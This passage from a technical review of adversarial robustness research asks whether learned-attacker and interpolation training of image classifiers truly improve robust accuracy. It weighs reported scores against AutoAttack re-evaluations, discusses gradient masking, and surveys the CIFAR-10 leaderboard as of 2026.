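Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST classifiers, so gradient attacks seem to overstate robustness on this dataset generally. But its lead over the best gradient-based attack was largest on L2LDA's classifier, at 5.56 points, compared with 2.01 points on the PGD-trained one. L2LDA training therefore probably caused some gradient masking on MNIST that it didn't cause on CIFAR-10.

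The same caution applies to Xiong and Hsieh's MNIST results. RNN-Adv's worst score across their five attacks was 1.23 points above that of PGD training, but all five attacks used gradients. A gradient-free search could change that comparison as much as it changed L2LDA's.

### Adversarial interpolation with a learned attacker

The highest robust accuracy that anyone has reported for a learned attacker comes from a side experiment by Jiang and colleagues. They started from adversarial interpolation training, a method by Haichao Zhang and Wei Xu that pairs each training image with a second, randomly chosen one. It perturbs the first image to change how similar its internal features are to those of the second. (The printed formula lowers the similarity, though the word "interpolation" suggests raising it.)

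The method also softens the label. With ten classes and the setting Jiang and colleagues used, the target is about 56% for the true class, 0% for the class of the second image and 5.6% for each of the other eight.

The original method finds its perturbation with a single gradient step. Jiang and colleagues replaced that step with their Grad attacker, which received the gradient of the feature similarity rather than of the loss. They trained a WRN-34-10 with each version.

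| Attack | Interpolation training | With the Grad attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.43% | 91.65% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 75.33% | 80.87% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 67.84% | 79.20% |
| CW, 20 steps | 64.79% | 74.88% |
| CW, 100 steps | 61.69% | 73.46% |

These figures are far higher than any others from that time. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Croce and Hein's evaluation had 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, even with additional training images.

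AutoAttack cut the original interpolation-trained classifier's accuracy from 68.7% to 36.45%, below that of ordinary PGD training. More PGD steps would not have exposed the problem. When Croce and Hein ran 100-step PGD with five restarts and a step size of ε/4, accuracy was still 71.42% with the cross-entropy loss and 66.61% with the CW loss. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than APGD with cross-entropy, a strong sign that the cross-entropy gradient was misleading.

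Targeting one class at a time made the attack much stronger. Accuracy was 49.40% under APGD with the untargeted DLR loss and 37.54% under the targeted version. The soft labels may partly explain this, because they train the classifier to give many wrong classes nearly equal probabilities. An untargeted attack may then follow a mixture of directions that partly cancel, while a targeted attack follows only one.

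The combined method's accuracies of 79.20% and 73.46% were measured with 100-step PGD and CW, the same two kinds of attack that had overestimated the base method's accuracy under attack by 30 points or more. If the combined classifier also lost 32 points, its accuracy would be about 41%. Croce and Hein tested four other classifiers with similar accuracy, about 90% or more on clean images and a reported 57% to 67% under attack. In those tests, the four classifiers' accuracy under attack fell to between 27% and 37%.

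None of this refutes the combined figure, because Croce and Hein tested Zhang and Xu's own network, not the one Jiang and colleagues trained. Training on the learned attacker's perturbations, which differ from those of the single gradient step, could have removed some of the weakness. The combined classifier's accuracy under PGD fell by only 1.67 points between 20 and 100 steps, while the base method's fell by 7.49. The smaller drop could mean that the attack had already found nearly all the adversarial examples, or that it had got stuck sooner.

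### The authors' own checks for gradient masking

Jiang and colleagues checked their ordinary L2L classifiers for gradient masking but report no such checks for the interpolation version. A classifier with masked gradients could also have passed these checks fairly easily.

One check was that PGD should get stronger with more steps. The base interpolation method passes, since its accuracy in their own table falls from 75.33% to 67.84%. Another was that PGD should succeed on every image once the budget is large enough. Their plot extends to ε = 1, where the attack can replace the entire image, so success there doesn't show that PGD works well at ε = 0.031.

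The random-search check tried 100,000 random perturbations of each test image. Accuracy fell only from 85.84% to 82.67% for the Grad classifier and from 85.35% to 83.10% for the 2-Step classifier. But random noise is a very weak attack in 3,072 dimensions. If the loss is linear near the image and the gradient has the same size at every pixel value, a typical draw raises the loss about 1% as much as FGSM does, and the best of 100,000 draws raises it less than 5% as much. Square Attack is also random, but it keeps each change that helps and builds on it, so it can make much more progress with only 5,000 queries.

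Jiang and colleagues' plots vary the budget and the number of steps, but not the step size at a fixed budget. The L2L classifiers were tested only with steps of about ε/10. On the interpolation-trained network, increasing PGD's step size from ε/4 to 2ε lowered accuracy from 71.42% to 62.52%. Croce and Hein think such a large step works as an informed random search, which helps when the loss surface is unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps.

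Croce and Hein's results also strengthen the suspicion that Jiang and colleagues' version of CW was too weak. The Grad classifier's accuracy was 5.8 points higher under that attack than under 100-step PGD, and the 2-Step classifier's was 5.0 points higher. When Croce and Hein ran the CW and cross-entropy losses with the same 100-step procedure and steps of ε/4, CW was at most 1.2 points weaker on every CIFAR-10 classifier at these budgets. The higher CW scores of the full-resolution L2L classifiers are therefore poor evidence against masking.

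### The missing scores

The two original papers, Croce and Hein's evaluation and RobustBench contain no AutoAttack score for Grad L2L, 2-Step L2L, RNN-Adv or RNN-TRADES. *Initial Query*, a language-model test on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces the full CIFAR-10 leaderboard from around 2024. L2LDA ranks 86th of 95 entries in that copy, one place below interpolation training, and the other four are absent.

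RobustBench requires a classifier to have generally non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for a given input, and run no optimization while classifying. Networks trained with a learned attacker would qualify because the attacker is used only during training. Anyone who has the weights, or retrains the networks, could run the test with a few lines of code.

Croce and Hein's tables allow a rough estimate of how much a score like Xiong and Hsieh's might change. Xiong and Hsieh's worst score on CIFAR-10 usually came from 100-step PGD or 100-step CW, so the next table compares the lower of those two scores in Croce and Hein's runs, which used steps of ε/4 and five restarts, with the AutoAttack score.

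| Classifier | Lower of PGD and CW | AutoAttack | Further drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.83% | 44.04% | 0.79 |
| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | 54.06% | 53.08% | 0.98 |
| L2LDA (Jang and colleagues) | 36.81% | 34.95% | 1.86 |
| FGSM with random start (Wong and colleagues) | 45.93% | 43.21% | 2.72 |
| Interpolation (Zhang and Xu) | 66.61% | 36.45% | 30.16 |

Even without the interpolation row, the drops differ by almost two points, as much as most of the gains in question, so the correction matters for comparisons between classifiers. Before AutoAttack, the FGSM-trained network was 1.10 points ahead of the PGD-trained one, and afterwards it was 0.83 points behind. RNN-Adv led PGD training on CIFAR-10 by 0.85 points on the Wide ResNet and 2.14 on VGG-16. Xiong and Hsieh at least compared networks with the same architecture, which should make the corrections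 more alike, but the smaller lead could still disappear or double.

On the Wide ResNet, RNN-TRADES had no clear lead over the original TRADES network to begin with. Its worst score was 54.11%, compared with 54.06% in the table above.

2-Step L2L had 52.12% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes a stronger version of that attack, would almost certainly be lower. The early-stopped PGD baseline of Jia and colleagues, on the same architecture, had 51.69% under AutoAttack. 2-Step L2L would beat that baseline only if AutoAttack's other losses and methods found almost no adversarial examples that PGD missed.

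AutoAttack's scores are also upper bounds on robust accuracy, though usually tight ones. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) used a program to choose the attacks and their step counts. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defences it tested, the resulting accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.09 points below AutoAttack's, and the learned attack MAMA gave similarly small reductions on most defences. But one entry in Carlini's copy of the leaderboard, a network containing a differential-equation solver, falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when transfer attacks are added to AutoAttack.

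### The leaderboard in 2026

The leading CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255 has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a very large network, from a 2024 paper by Bartoldson and colleagues on scaling laws for robustness. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse modifies the activations of an already trained network. The RobustBench model list of Croce and colleagues ranks it second, with 73.10%. The scores probably differ because RobustBench is meant to report the lowest credible score from any attack, and a stronger attack may have reduced the AutoAttack figure. Bunzel counts 98 robust models in this category, none newer than 2024.

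The best score has risen by 14 points since Croce and Hein's evaluation, and most of that seems to come from more training images and larger networks. In one 2020 paper, a WideResNet-70-16 scores 57.14% without additional images and 65.87% with them. Size helps much more when there are enough images. With additional images, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to the 70-16 adds 3.11 points in the same paper, while going from a 34-20 to the 70-16 without them adds only 0.32.

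Later entries replaced the collected images with synthetic ones from generative models. A 2023 classifier used 50 million of them, a thousand times the number in CIFAR-10's training set, and reached 70.69%.

Learned attackers had no visible part in this. The highest entry with any learned component in its attack is LAS-AT, at 57.61%, and it keeps PGD's update rule. It ranks 42nd overall, but is only half a point behind the best classifier trained without additional or synthetic images. No classifier on the list combines a learned attacker with tens of millions of synthetic images, so we can't tell from the list whether a learned attacker would still help with that much data.
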